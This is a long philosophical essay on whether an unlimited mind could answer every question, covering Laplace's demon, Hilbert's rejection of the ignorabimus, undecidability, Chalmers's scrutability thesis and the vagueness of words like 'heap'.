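# Could an Unlimited Mind Answer Every Question? Information, Reasoning, Undecidability and Value

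## The claim, and four meanings of unlimited ability

One common view is that a mind with all the relevant information and no limits on its reasoning could answer any question that has an answer. Philosophers and scientists have argued about versions of this view for two centuries, and logicians and computer scientists joined them in the twentieth century. The view has come back in discussions of superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often assume such a machine's power would be practically unbounded, and they connect this assumption to a passage that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814.

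### From Laplace to Hilbert

Laplace's *Essay on probabilities* describes an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything that exists, and can analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". He reasoned that nothing happens without a cause, so each state of the universe follows from the one before. He held that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that we attribute it to chance only because of our ignorance.

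Laplace's favourite evidence was the comet that had terrified Europe in 1456 as a sign of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace judged that observation confirmed Clairaut's calculation. Better data and better analysis alone had made the comet predictable. Human minds, in his view, would always remain infinitely far from the vast intelligence, but he thought they lacked only data and analysis.

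Emil du Bois-Reymond, a Berlin physiologist who had studied electricity in nerves, argued in his 1872 "ignoramus et ignorabimus" lecture that this intelligence, even with everything Laplace had given it, could not explain feeling or thought. He said that if we had "astronomical knowledge" of a muscle, and could calculate the position and motion of every part at any moment past or future, its contraction would be as plain to us as the movements of the planets. With the same knowledge of a brain, we would know which atoms move when a person hears music or suffers a raging pain in the face, but not why that movement comes with any feeling. He imagined someone reassembling Caesar, atom by atom, as he stood at the Rubicon. The copy would have Caesar's memories and ambitions, but the mind that placed the atoms would not understand how their arrangement came to think.

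Du Bois-Reymond supported this partly with physics. He argued that energy is conserved and motion produces only more motion or potential energy, so a mechanical account of the brain is complete and has no gap for sensation to fill. That may show that mechanics leaves sensation out, but it does not show that no mind could ever have the concepts to connect the two. On that point he relied mostly on his own inability to conceive of a connection. He still concluded that scientists must admit *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about consciousness and the nature of matter and force. About ordinary puzzles, he thought, they can admit *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and expect to know one day.

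The word became a slogan, and the German mathematician David Hilbert spent thirty years attacking it. In *Mathematical Problems*, his address to the international congress in Paris, Hilbert (1900) declared that "in mathematics there is no ignorabimus". He believed that every definite mathematical problem has an exact settlement, either an answer or a proof that no solution of the desired kind exists, as with the ancient problem of squaring the circle. One of his examples was whether infinitely many prime numbers have the form 2ⁿ + 1. He held that a finite number of purely logical steps must settle such a question, however helpless mathematicians might feel before it. He conceded that nobody had proved this, and he wondered whether it was true only of mathematics or whether it was a general law of the mind that every question it asks must be answerable.

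By 1930 he had made up his mind about that, at least for science. In *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, Smith recounts how Hilbert, close to retirement, spoke in his home city of Königsberg to the same scientific society that had heard du Bois-Reymond in 1872. In the radio version, which Smith translates, Hilbert rejected the ignorabimus for mathematics and, "in my opinion", for natural science too, and ended with "We must know, We will know." The day before the speech, at a neighbouring conference, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced a theorem that poses a problem for part of this programme. Any consistent list of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could write out leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted.

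Du Bois-Reymond and Hilbert were partly discussing different kinds of question. Du Bois-Reymond's riddles are about what something *is*, or how one thing gives rise to another, while Hilbert's examples have yes-or-no answers. When Hilbert extended his optimism from mathematics to nature, he cited past successes and expressed confidence, but he gave no argument that extended to consciousness.

### Questions, programs and proofs

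Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to reason about precisely, and many other questions can be broken down into them. "How many moons does Jupiter have?" becomes "More than ten?", "More than fifty?" and so on. "Why" and "how" questions are hard to break down this way, which is one reason the ignorabimus is hard to state precisely. A question has a *determinate answer* if the facts fix the answer, whether or not anyone can find it.

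A *program* is a finite list of instructions so exact that a machine can follow them without judgement. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the *Turing machine*, named after Alan Turing. It has a finite program and unlimited memory. It can run for any finite amount of time, even longer than the age of the universe, but it must stop to give an answer.

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to check every proof. A *proof* in such a system is a finite chain of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. This definition is a strict version of Hilbert's 1900 demand that a solution proceed in finitely many steps from finitely many exactly stated hypotheses. Because a program can check proofs, a program can also search for them by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first,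 and keeping the strings that pass the check. This procedure is extremely slow, but it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one in the system.

The last distinction is between a single question and an infinite family of questions. "Is 91 prime?" is a single question, while "Is *n* prime?" is a family with one member for every whole number *n*. Computer scientists apply the word *decidable* to families. A family is decidable if one program, given any member, stops with the correct answer, and undecidable if no such program exists.

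People often misapply the word "decidable" to single questions. Consider whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The question is still open, and theHigherGeometer (2026), in a Mathstodon post on 1 December, offered it as a candidate for the hardest conjecture that is easy to explain. Now consider two programs, one that prints "yes" and stops and another that prints "no" and stops. If the question has a determinate answer, one of these programs gives it, so the question is trivially "decidable", even though nobody knows which program is right. The same argument holds for any finite list of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and one of the 1,024 programs that print them gets all ten right. The argument fails for an infinite family of questions, because a finite program cannot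 store infinitely many unrelated answers and needs a method of producing them.

So for any single yes-or-no question with a determinate answer, some program gives the right answer. But a mind can lack a way to tell the right program from the wrong one. Answering a question, in any sense worth debating, therefore means reaching the right answer in a way that gives good reason to believe it, which a lucky guess does not.

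### Four kinds of unlimited reasoner

The word "unlimited" in the claim is ambiguous, and the older literature already used it in two ways. Laplace's intelligence has no stated bounds. By contrast, Leibniz, whom du Bois-Reymond quotes, argued in 1697 that if the world is a finite number of atoms obeying mechanical laws, a *finite* mind could foresee everything that will happen in it within a given time. Modern discussions need at least four meanings, and the twin prime question shows how they differ.

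The weakest is the *physically bounded machine*, which has as much hardware and time as the laws of physics allow. This is what Heninger and Johnson mean by superintelligence. It could list twin primes up to some huge number, but that wouldn't settle whether there are infinitely many, since there may always be another pair further on. It could also look for a proof, and would succeed if there is one short enough to find and write down in our universe. Such a machine would already be very powerful. Existing AI systems fall far short of any physical limit, yet *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that they solved dozens of open problems in a few months, alone or with humans. The Riemann hypothesis, which was on Hilbert's list in 1900, was solved on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its internal Claude models. Results like these are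 good evidence that many famous questions stayed open because our reasoning was too weak. They are much weaker evidence that every question has a proof to be found, because only problems that had a proof could have been solved this way.

A *Turing machine* has no physical limits. It can run the slow search through every proof in some formal system, stopping when it finds a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes or a proof that there are not. If one of these proofs exists, the machine will find it, even if the proof has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms, though the answer is only as trustworthy as the system's axioms. If neither proof exists, the search goes on forever. Counting pairs directly would not settle the question, even with unlimited memory, because no finite stretch of numbers shows whether more pairs lie beyond it.

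An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine that also receives correct answers to some family of questions that no program can answer, usually "Does this program ever stop?" To investigate whether there are infinitely many twin primes, the machine can generate, for each number *n*, a small program that searches for a pair above *n* and stops when it finds one. It queries the oracle about each program in order. If the twin primes run out, the oracle eventually replies "never stops", and the machine can halt and report that there are only finitely many. An ordinary Turing machine has no comparable way to reach that answer unless a proof exists. But if the twin primes never run out, the oracle replies "stops" every time, and the machine keeps going without ever being able to report that there are infinitely many. For that it needs a stronger oracle, which can tell whether machines equipped with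 the first oracle ever stop. A single query to the stronger oracle, about whether the procedure just described ever halts, is enough to settle the question.

The *ideal reasoner* is a mind that knows everything that can be known by reasoning alone, has unlimited time and memory, and makes no errors. *Constructing the World* (Chalmers, 2012) describes a similar mind, the "Laplacean intellect", which becomes a "Laplacean demon" only once it also has Laplace's data. Whether the ideal reasoner needs a proof to find out if the twin primes run out depends on what counts as reasoning. If it can complete infinitely many steps, it can check all the numbers, without an oracle. If every piece of its reasoning must be finite, it needs a proof, but it isn't restricted to a fixed list of axioms and can adopt a new one when it sees that the axiom is justified. It can also consider questions that the oracle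 machine can't, including much of philosophy, because an oracle for whether programs stop only helps with questions that can be turned into questions about programs.

Each of the first three reasoners can do everything the previous one can, and more. The ideal reasoner is harder to rank because, on the finite reading, nobody has shown that pure reasoning would reach every answer an oracle supplies directly. The ideal reasoner is also the meaning people most easily adopt without noticing. An argument that starts with a perfect mind and ends with a machine that somebody might build has switched from one meaning of unlimited ability to another.

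### How the claim can become empty

The claim that an unlimited mind can answer every question that has an answer is true by definition if "has an answer" means "can be answered by an unlimited mind". It is then like "every bachelor is unmarried", and a defender can dismiss any question the mind couldn't answer by saying that it has no answer. The claim has content only if the facts determine what counts as an answer, independently of who could find it.

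"Enough information" allows the same cheat. If the information may include the answer, any mind that can read it can answer the question. Chalmers guards against a subtler version in defending scrutability, the thesis that ideal reasoning could work out all truths from a small class of basic ones. Someone could code the entire state of the world into one number and call that number the basic truth. He therefore requires that the basic truths use a limited stock of concepts and avoid such "trivializing mechanisms". Defining a mind as one that can answer anything would also make the claim trivial, so the definitions of the four reasoners above refer to time, memory, oracles and reasoning instead of success.

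With those escapes ruled out, the claim could be false. It is that if the facts fix the answer to a question, a reasoner given information that does not include the answer, even in disguise, will reach the right answer and have good reason to believe it. This is a separate claim for each of the four reasoners, and an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

### Where an answer can fail

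Missing information and weak reasoning are two of the obstacles. There are others, and some of them would stop even the strongest reasoner.

- Complete physical information may leave some truths out, such as what it is like to see red. An ideal reasoner with only that information might never get to them.
- The question may have no determinate answer. Nobody can find the smallest number of grains that makes a heap, because the word "heap" probably has no such border.
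- A mind may be unable to form a concept that the answer needs, as a dog cannot form the concept of a prime number.
- The evidence may be lost, out of reach or too coarse. Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos theory that tiny errors of measurement put some predictions beyond any physical machine.
- For some infinite families no single program gets every member right. This stops the Turing machine, and a suitable oracle gets around it.
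- A program may exist and need more steps than the universe has room for. Only the physically bounded machine fails here.
- The accepted axioms may neither prove nor refute a statement, and then everything turns on whether a mind could justify new ones.
- The question may be about the answerer. A machine that predicts its own next action may be free to do the opposite.
- Questions of value may have no answer independent of what people want, or may have one that reasoning cannot reach.
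- "What shall we do?" asks for a decision, and a complete list of the facts may still leave the decision to be made.
- The mind may find the right answer and the person who asked may have no way to tell it from a wrong one.

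## Whether complete information and perfect reasoning would yield every truth

The most developed defence of the claim is *Constructing the World*, in which the philosopher David Chalmers tries to preserve what he thinks is right in Laplace's idea. He calls a truth *scrutable* from a set of basic truths if an ideal reasoner could work it out from them. He revises his account of what the reasoner needs to know at the start several times before settling on one.

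### Four versions of the thesis

Laplace's version, which Chalmers calls *Laplacean Scrutability*, is that an ideal reasoner who knew the laws of physics and the position of everything at one moment could know every truth. Chalmers tests it on an election with three candidates. The ideal reasoner, known as Laplace's demon, should know today who will win tomorrow. But if quantum mechanics is indeterministic, as it appears to be, the laws and the present state of the world may leave all three results open, in which case more intelligence would not help the demon.

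Chalmers's remedy is to give the demon the whole distribution of matter through space and time instead of a snapshot, along with basic truths to fill any other gaps. This gives *Inferential Scrutability*: there is a compact class of truths such that an ideal reasoner who knew all of them would be in a position to know every other truth. "Compact" means, roughly, that the basic truths use only a few kinds of concept. Chalmers admits that the demon is then no longer predicting anything in Laplace's sense. It still has to work out who wins tomorrow's election, but its data already include the arrangement of tomorrow's particles.

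The next problem is that a demon who *knows* the basic truths has to live in the world they describe. If our world contains no demons, that is a truth no demon could know. If we add a demon, it must also know everything about itself, and its mind would have to be as complex as the universe of which it is a small part. Self-prediction and truths that nobody ever knows cause similar trouble. So Chalmers moves the demon outside the world and has it treat the basic truths as a hypothesis. According to *Conditional Scrutability*, an ideal reasoner could know that *if* the basic truths hold, then so does any given truth about our world. For example, a demon in another world can work out that a world like ours contains no demons.

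The reasoner might still rely on chemistry it has learned to get from "this basin is full of H₂O" to "this basin is full of water". It would then be using information beyond the basic truths. *A Priori Scrutability*, the version Chalmers cares about most, rules this out. It requires that the reasoner could know the conditional *a priori*, which means with a justification that does not depend on experience.

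### What goes into the base

Chalmers argues that a perfect reasoner could work out at least the ordinary truths about the world around us from a base he calls PQTI. P stands for the truths of physics and Q for truths about conscious experience ("qualia"). T is a "that's all" clause, meaning that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the base requires. I stands for indexical truths, which are about who the reasoner is and what time it is for them.

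The argument for Q is a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she walks out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. If so, even perfect reasoning from P would not have given her this knowledge.

Physicalists, who think that the physical facts fix all the others, can reply in two ways (Howell 2015). An *a priori* physicalist holds that Mary could have deduced what red is like from inside the room. An *a posteriori* physicalist grants that she could not, but denies that this shows the truth about red to be anything over and above the physical truths. Only the a priori reply helps Laplace, because a posteriori physicalists, even if they are right that everything is physical, have to agree that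 reasoning from physics would leave Mary ignorant. Whether complete physical information is enough for a mind to work out every truth is therefore a separate question from whether everything is physical, and Chalmers can add Q without asking a posteriori physicalists to give up physicalism.

Adding Q to the data is not enough for Mary, though, because a reasoner can use Q only if she already has the concepts needed to understand it. If someone slips a note under Mary's door saying that tomatoes cause experiences of phenomenal red, she can read the words and still lack the concept of phenomenal red.

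The base includes I, the self-locating truths, because a complete history of the universe is like a map with no "you are here" on it. A demon could know everything that happens on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday without knowing that today is Tuesday. It could not work this out by finding the day on which a demon sees the clock it is now seeing, because "I am now seeing this clock" is already a self-locating truth. The missing information amounts only to "I am this one" and "now is this moment", but no quantity of impersonal data can replace it.

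T covers negative truths. A list of things that exist does not, by itself, rule out things missing from the list. However long the demon reasons about the particles and experiences in its data, it cannot conclude that there are no ghosts unless it also knows that the data are complete. It is hard to say exactly what this clause should state. In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, Chalmers gives one example, that all "positive" truths are scrutable from the rest of the base, where a positive truth is one that would stay true if the world had more in it. This is very close to putting part of the thesis into the premises. Chalmers acknowledges the resemblance and takes it as a sign of how flexible the framework is. The move is fair if we only want to know what follows from what, but it is less helpful for finding out about the world, because no observation can establish that nothing else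 exists.

Chalmers also has to stop the base from becoming trivial. He rules out both the single number that codes the state of the world and a base made up of sentences of the form "proposition such-and-such is true", with one for every truth. To exclude these, he first limits the base to a small number of families of expressions, such as the words of physics or the words for experience. He thinks fewer than ten families would be ideal and more than a hundred would be "pushing things". Words like "London", "kangaroo" and "car" should mostly stay out, since the point is to derive truths about kangaroos from something more basic. He also bans trivialising mechanisms, which he illustrates but declines to define.

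This rule limits the vocabulary used to state the truths, but not how many are included or whether the answer to a given question is among them. If the question is whether a certain patient is in pain, PQTI already contains the answer, as part of Q. So the thesis is weaker than the claim that a mind could work out the answer from information that doesn't include it. The two claims are nearly equivalent for truths about kangaroos and elections, but completely different for truths about experience, because Q already includes those truths.

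### From particles to ordinary things

Even with all of PQTI, why think that anyone could work out truths about kangaroos from truths about particles? An older plan was to define every concept in terms of a few basic ones. The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried this in 1928, starting from a single relation of similarity between experiences. His attempt is widely thought to have failed, partly because almost every definition of an ordinary word has counterexamples.

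Chalmers thinks the counterexamples themselves show that definitions are unnecessary. His main illustration comes from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has just sold the Ford, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and well justified, but it isn't knowledge. Readers can tell this even though the story doesn't contain the word "know" and philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge, despite proposals with as many as fourteen clauses. So a person can correctly apply a concept to a case described in other words without a definition, and apparently without gathering evidence.

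This is a good argument against the need for definitions, but a much weaker one for the whole thesis. Gettier's story already describes familiar things such as beliefs, cars and cities, and a reader would find it much harder to judge a case from a list of particle positions.

Chalmers tries to cover that distance with an imaginary device called the Cosmoscope. It is a virtual-reality machine that holds all the information in P, Q and I. Its user can zoom in on any place at any time, have an imaginative experience just like the one a given person was having then, find out where and when the user is, and calculate what would have happened if things had been different. The argument runs as follows:

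1. With a Cosmoscope, a reasoner could find out any ordinary truth.
2. Anything a reasoner could find out with a Cosmoscope, an ideal reasoner could find out from P, Q and I alone.
3. So every ordinary truth is scrutable from P, Q and I (with T added for the negative ones).

Premise 1 is easy to believe. Suppose historians who could observe any past event wanted to know who wrote an unsigned letter. They could watch the writer at work and, if they suspected dictation, sample the writer's thoughts. It is hard to think of an ordinary fact about the past that they couldn't discover this way.

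Most of the difficulty lies in Premise 2. Chalmers can defend it by pointing out that the device has no information beyond the base. It only calculates and helps the user imagine, and an ideal reasoner could do both unaided. The calculating seems unproblematic, but the imagining is more doubtful. People recognise faces, handwriting and sarcasm by looking and listening, and many could not say which features they rely on. Someone who reads a list of coordinates has nothing to look at. Chalmers therefore needs an ideal reasoner who can turn the list into a mental picture and recognise what it shows. This is coherent, but it takes much more than logic, and the ideal reasoner must share our ways of seeing things as well as being cleverer than we are.

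### Does the reasoner need background knowledge?

The Cosmoscope argument supports Conditional Scrutability at most. Historians who use the device bring a lifetime of experience with them, and their conclusions may depend on some of it. To establish the a priori version, Chalmers has to show that the conclusions don't depend on that experience.

In *Constructing the World Lecture 3*, Chalmers (2010) began with a reasoner who suspends every belief based on experience, then considers the hypothesis that PQTI is true. The reasoner can still work out what would follow, because the hypothesis is rich enough to replace the suspended beliefs. If the reasoning works without those beliefs, its justification does not depend on them.

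Chalmers's other main argument, which has attracted more criticism, depends on what he calls frontloading. Suppose a doctor sees a child's rash and concludes that the child has measles. The rash justifies the diagnosis, but the doctor could have known before the visit that *if* a child has a rash like that, the child has measles. Seeing this rash is not part of the justification for that conditional. The general principle is that whenever evidence justifies a conclusion, a reasoner could know "if this is the evidence, then this is the conclusion" without relying on the evidence. The doctor's conditional still rests on medical training, so we add the training to the "if" clause, and keep going until the clause includes everything from experience that the conditional rested on.

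Now apply this to the water in the basin:

1. Suppose a reasoner can know "if PQTI, then there is water in the basin", but only with the help of some evidence E from experience.
2. By the frontloading principle, it could know "if PQTI *and* E, then there is water in the basin" without relying on E.
3. E is itself a fact about the world, and PQTI is supposed to cover such facts. So E is either in PQTI already or follows from it a priori.
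4. E therefore adds nothing to the "if", and the reasoner can know "if PQTI, then there is water in the basin" a priori.

Heck concludes in *Against Frontloading* and *The Frontloading Argument* (2018) that the argument cannot establish what Chalmers wants from it, because it requires extra premises that would prove A Priori Scrutability on their own and are arguably far stronger than that thesis. If so, the frontloading is redundant, and anyone who doubted the conclusion has at least as much reason to doubt the premises. Step 3 is an obvious place to look for such a premise. If E is "chemists have found that water is H₂O", then claiming that E follows a priori from PQTI amounts to claiming that one more ordinary truth is a priori scrutable, which is the point in dispute.

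Chalmers's glossary includes a "Core Evidence thesis", according to which all knowledge ultimately rests on introspection of one's own experience and perception of basic qualities such as shape, position and colour. Such evidence is much closer to what PQTI contains than a finding in chemistry is. This makes step 3 easier to accept, but only for people who accept the thesis, which is a contested theory about the foundations of all human knowledge. To that extent, Heck seems right that frontloading shifts the burden of proof without discharging it.

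Schroeter (2014), in *Scrutability and Epistemic Updating*, questions the same step from weaker to stronger versions. She thinks this step depends on controversial views about how we ought to answer questions of the form "What is *x*?" Semantic externalists, who hold that the meaning of a word like "water" depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, have good reason to reject those views. On their view, people investigating what water is may properly rely on what they and their community have learned about it so far, and need not be applying a rule they could have written down before they learned anything.

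In *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, Elpidorou disputes Chalmers and Jackson's earlier argument that ordinary truths, leaving experience aside, follow a priori from P, T and I. He contends that the argument doesn't establish this conclusion and that physicalists need not accept it. He focuses on the principle that, roughly, anyone who has properly mastered a concept can tell from a complete microphysical description how it applies. This principle is contentious. A five-year-old who asks for water and knows it when she sees it has mastered the concept by any normal standard, but it is far from clear that this mastery, even with unlimited reasoning, would let her pick out the water from a list of quarks and electrons. A defender could say that she hasn't *fully* mastered the concept until she can, but that would make the principle true by definition, and it could no longer support the argument.

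The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt about whether any knowledge is really a priori. Polger points out that without a priori knowledge, the thesis shrinks to the claim that every truth can be deduced from PQTI. That claim is close to Carnap's old project, and Chalmers himself finds the claim implausible. Chalmers answers Quine at length with an account of how to tell a change of mind from a change in what one's words mean.

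These disputes matter a great deal for Chalmers's theory of meaning, but less for the question of what an unlimited mind could find out. If the critics are right and the reasoner also needs some chemistry, or a history of how people have used the word "water", we can add that to the base. The base would no longer be small and elegant, and might need thousands of additional facts about ordinary words, but a mind with unlimited memory could still use it. The critics have given reasons to doubt that the truths about water follow *a priori*, but they have not produced an ordinary truth that a perfect reasoner with a Cosmoscope and a normal education could not discover.

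### Mathematical truths

Mathematics is the obvious place to look for a counterexample. Gödel's theorem implies that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, leave some truths about those numbers unproved if the axioms are consistent. Chalmers replies that a truth can be unprovable from these axioms and still be knowable by reasoning. For example, the axioms do not prove that they are consistent. But anyone justified in believing that the axioms are true is also justified in believing that they never lead to a contradiction, because truths don't contradict each other.

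He also allows the ideal reasoner infinitely long proofs, which let it check every whole number in turn. By nesting these checks, it could settle every statement about the whole numbers. The answer to Gödel therefore depends on that idealisation. Without infinite proofs, the reasoner would have to keep finding justified new axioms, with no guarantee that it always could.

Set theory is harder, because some of its questions are about collections whose members could not all be checked one by one, even in an endless list. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is bigger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. It can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. Chalmers allows three possibilities: the question may have no determinate answer; a new axiom that the ideal reasoner would find justified may settle it; or, if neither is true, the hypothesis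 or its negation is added to the base.

With the last option available, mathematics cannot refute the thesis. Mathematical words form a single family under Chalmers's rule, so the base could apparently contain every mathematical truth and still count as compact. This does not harm his project of finding a small vocabulary for describing the world, but it defeats any argument that the unlimited mind could *answer* the question, since a mind that has the continuum hypothesis among its premises has not worked it out. Chalmers is prepared to add moral principles to the base as well if reasoning from the other truths does not yield them.

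### An ideal reasoner and an actual machine

*Varieties of Apriority* (2012), a short supplement to the book, counts a truth as knowable a priori when it is possible that someone knows it a priori, even if that someone is not human and could not fit inside our universe. Much of the thesis's plausibility comes from this. If someone objects that the calculation is too long, the data too large or the imagining too difficult, the reply is that the ideal reasoner can manage it. That reply is legitimate because Chalmers wants to know which truths are connected to which, but none of this automatically carries over to a reasoner with limits.

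The definition also excludes the ideal reasoner's doubts about its own reasoning. Suppose PQTI includes the fact that the reasoner has just taken a drug that scrambles its thinking. Even if its reasoning is flawless, it has grounds to distrust every conclusion it reaches. Chalmers therefore defines scrutability in terms of "insulated" degrees of belief, which leave such doubts out. An actual machine, however, may make mistakes, and it ought to take evidence of them into account.

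Chalmers does not think that anyone could know all of the base, PQTI, partly because it covers the distant past and regions of space too far away to observe. His optimism explicitly depends on knowledge of the fundamental truths, and he finds it "far from clear" to what extent we can know them. On his view, when we fail to answer a philosophical question, either our reasoning falls short of the ideal or we are missing some of the basic truths.

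A physically bounded machine has both problems, and the thesis gives no estimate of how much either would limit it. A machine with most of the base may still lack most of the answers. If it has surveyed 99 per cent of the universe and found no ghosts, it still lacks the clause that would let it conclude that there are none. But it may need almost none of the base to answer the questions people usually ask. A sample of the suspect's handwriting could be enough to show who wrote the unsigned letter. If all such evidence burned a century ago, a demon that could see every particle could still name the writer, but that wouldn't help the machine.

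## Questions with no answer and questions a mind cannot frame

The claim covers only questions that have a determinate answer, so a mind may leave the others unanswered, but it has to know which ones they are. In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler asked why there are exactly six planets. He explained the number by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, into the five gaps between the planets' orbits. There are more than six planets, so the question has a *false presupposition*, and the best any mind could do is correct it.

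In 1949 the English philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the *category mistake* with a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all these are organised, but the visitor takes it to be one more building. Ryle thought that people make the same mistake when they treat the mind as an extra thing that acts on the body. If he was right, some of the old puzzles about mind and matter were confusions. But people can ask du Bois-Reymond's question, why certain movements in the brain come with feeling, without treating the mind as an extra thing.

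People easily dismiss hard questions as confused ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of where a snake's tail begins. The question has an answer, though it sounds like a joke: the tail begins where the rib cage ends. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat because Ernst Mach had ridiculed the question as having no definite answer.

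### How many grains make a heap?

Vague words cause more trouble than either of these mistakes, because nearly every word outside logic and mathematics is vague. The standard example, which Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, also uses, starts with a million grains of sand:

1. A million grains, suitably piled up, are a heap.
2. Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So after 999,999 removals, the single grain that remains is a heap.

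The conclusion is absurd and the first step is obviously true, so the second step must be false. But in ordinary logic, that means some number of grains makes a heap when one grain fewer would not, and nobody can say what that number is.

More information often helps with borderline cases. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive, she can try a better test. Philosophers call a case an "absolute borderline case" if no possible method could settle it. Many think there is nothing to find out in such a case, because speakers have never fixed the word's meaning precisely enough.

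*Supervaluationism*, a well-known version of this view, holds that there are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "This pile is a heap" may be neither, even though "this pile is either a heap or not a heap" is true. An unlimited mind asked about such a pile should then report that there is no fact of the matter. This is no failure, since it could also give the exact number of grains, their arrangement and everything anyone has ever called a heap.

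The mind runs into difficulty when it has to go through the whole series, one pile at a time. If it says "heap" for a while and then switches to "no fact", it switches at an exact pile, and that looks like the sharp boundary that was not supposed to exist. Degrees of truth don't remove the boundary, because some pile would then be the first whose degree is less than 1. Supervaluationists usually reply that "borderline" is vague too, so there are borderline cases of being borderline, and so on.

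Philosophers have tested this reply by imagining omniscient speakers. Timothy Williamson argued that if several of them were cooperative and equally cautious, they would all stop saying "yes" at the same pile, so there must be a boundary for them to know. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, objects that if it is indeterminate whether a pile is a heap, it is also indeterminate whether a speaker has obeyed the instruction "say 'yes' if and only if this is a heap", so we have no reason to expect all cooperative speakers to react in the same way.

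Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, defends supervaluationism differently. He suggests that God's "yes" would change gradually along the series until it was definitely no longer a "yes". Paganini (2010), in *God's silence*, finds this unconvincing. She imagines God judging a line of women whose heights run from two metres down to one. If a woman is definitely a borderline case of "tall", a cooperative God would say so, which is more helpful than mumbling. But she argues that if there is really no boundary, the line must also include women about whom no such classification is definitely true, however many times we repeat "borderline", and God would have nothing cooperative to say about them.

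If Paganini is right, even a mind that knows everything cannot always answer "no fact", though it isn't ignorant of anything. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, also by Dorr, someone can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full, and a friend asks whether it is "pretty full". On Dorr's account, the speaker can have good reason, unrelated to ignorance, to say neither "yes" nor "no".

### Whether perfect discrimination would find the boundary

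Williamson (1994) defends *epistemicism* in *Vagueness*. On this view, we *are* ignorant of something, because there is a grain whose removal turns a heap into something else, and we can't know which one. The meaning of "heap" depends on how many people use the word. If they had used it a little differently, the boundary would have been slightly different and nobody would have noticed. So even if you guess correctly that the smallest heap has 412 grains, you could easily have been wrong, and a belief that could easily have been wrong is not knowledge.

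This explanation relies on our limitations. According to Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, the actual meaning of a vague word differs from some of its possible meanings in ways that native speakers cannot discriminate. A mind with perfect discrimination could notice those differences. *The omniscient speaker puzzle* (Domosławski 2024) discusses a thought experiment about such a mind by the philosopher Adam Sennet. Barney detects every use of the word "rich" in his community and knows how use determines meaning. He wants the boundary for "rich" to stay at $40,000, so whenever someone's remark would move it, he arranges another that moves it back. Jessica, who has never heard of this scheme, correctly believes that the boundary is $40,000, but she doesn't know it.

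Sennet meant this as a problem for epistemicists, who have to explain why Jessica is ignorant when the boundary could not easily have moved. Domosławski thinks they can, for instance by saying that she had no reliable method and could easily have guessed another figure. Neither explanation applies to Barney, because the boundary could not move without his knowledge and he does not have to guess.

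So if epistemicism is true, a mind like Barney's could know how many grains make a heap, but it would need a complete record of how people use the word and the rule that determines its meaning from that use. Laplace's demon would have the record, but a physically bounded machine would not. Sennet's story simply gives Barney the rule, but nobody has ever stated it, and it may not be possible to work it out by reasoning.

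If it isn't, epistemicism and scrutability cannot both be true, because the truth about the smallest heap would not follow from Chalmers's base. Williamson suggests in *What makes it a heap?* that one of the deepest sources of resistance to epistemicism is the idea that all truths are accessible from the truths of a precise natural science. Chalmers's base includes more than natural science, but his thesis is close to that idea. Many philosophers would keep the idea and deny that heaps have an exact boundary, since it would take something like a miracle for our careless use of "heap" to pick out one exact number.

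### Wittgenstein, Carnap and the table

Some philosophers have looked for a general rule for telling which questions have answers. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in proposition 6.5 of his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that if a question can be put at all, it can also be answered. Earlier in the book he argued that a meaningful statement pictures a possible arrangement of things, and that to understand it is to know how the world would be if it were true. On this view, to ask a question is to ask whether a possible arrangement is actual, and there is an answer because the world either is arranged that way or isn't.

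This is a reason to think that every real question has a determinate answer, but not that anyone could find it. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives the example of the number of cells in a dinosaur named Bob, who lived in 90 million BC where Wolpert's house now stands. We understand the question but will never know the answer. If Wittgenstein's claim is that someone could always find the answer, it is false for any mind without something like Laplace's data. If the claim is only that every real question has an answer, it risks becoming empty, because a defender can say that any counterexample was never a real question.

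Rudolf Carnap offered a more useful test in 1950. He thought that when people start talking about a new kind of thing, such as numbers, they adopt a *framework*, a set of rules for using the new words. Questions asked within the framework have ordinary answers. For example, anyone who follows the rules for numbers can prove that there is a prime greater than 100. But philosophers who ask whether numbers *really* exist are asking a question from outside the framework. Carnap thought the only sensible question they could be asking was whether to adopt the framework, which is a practical decision about whether it is useful.

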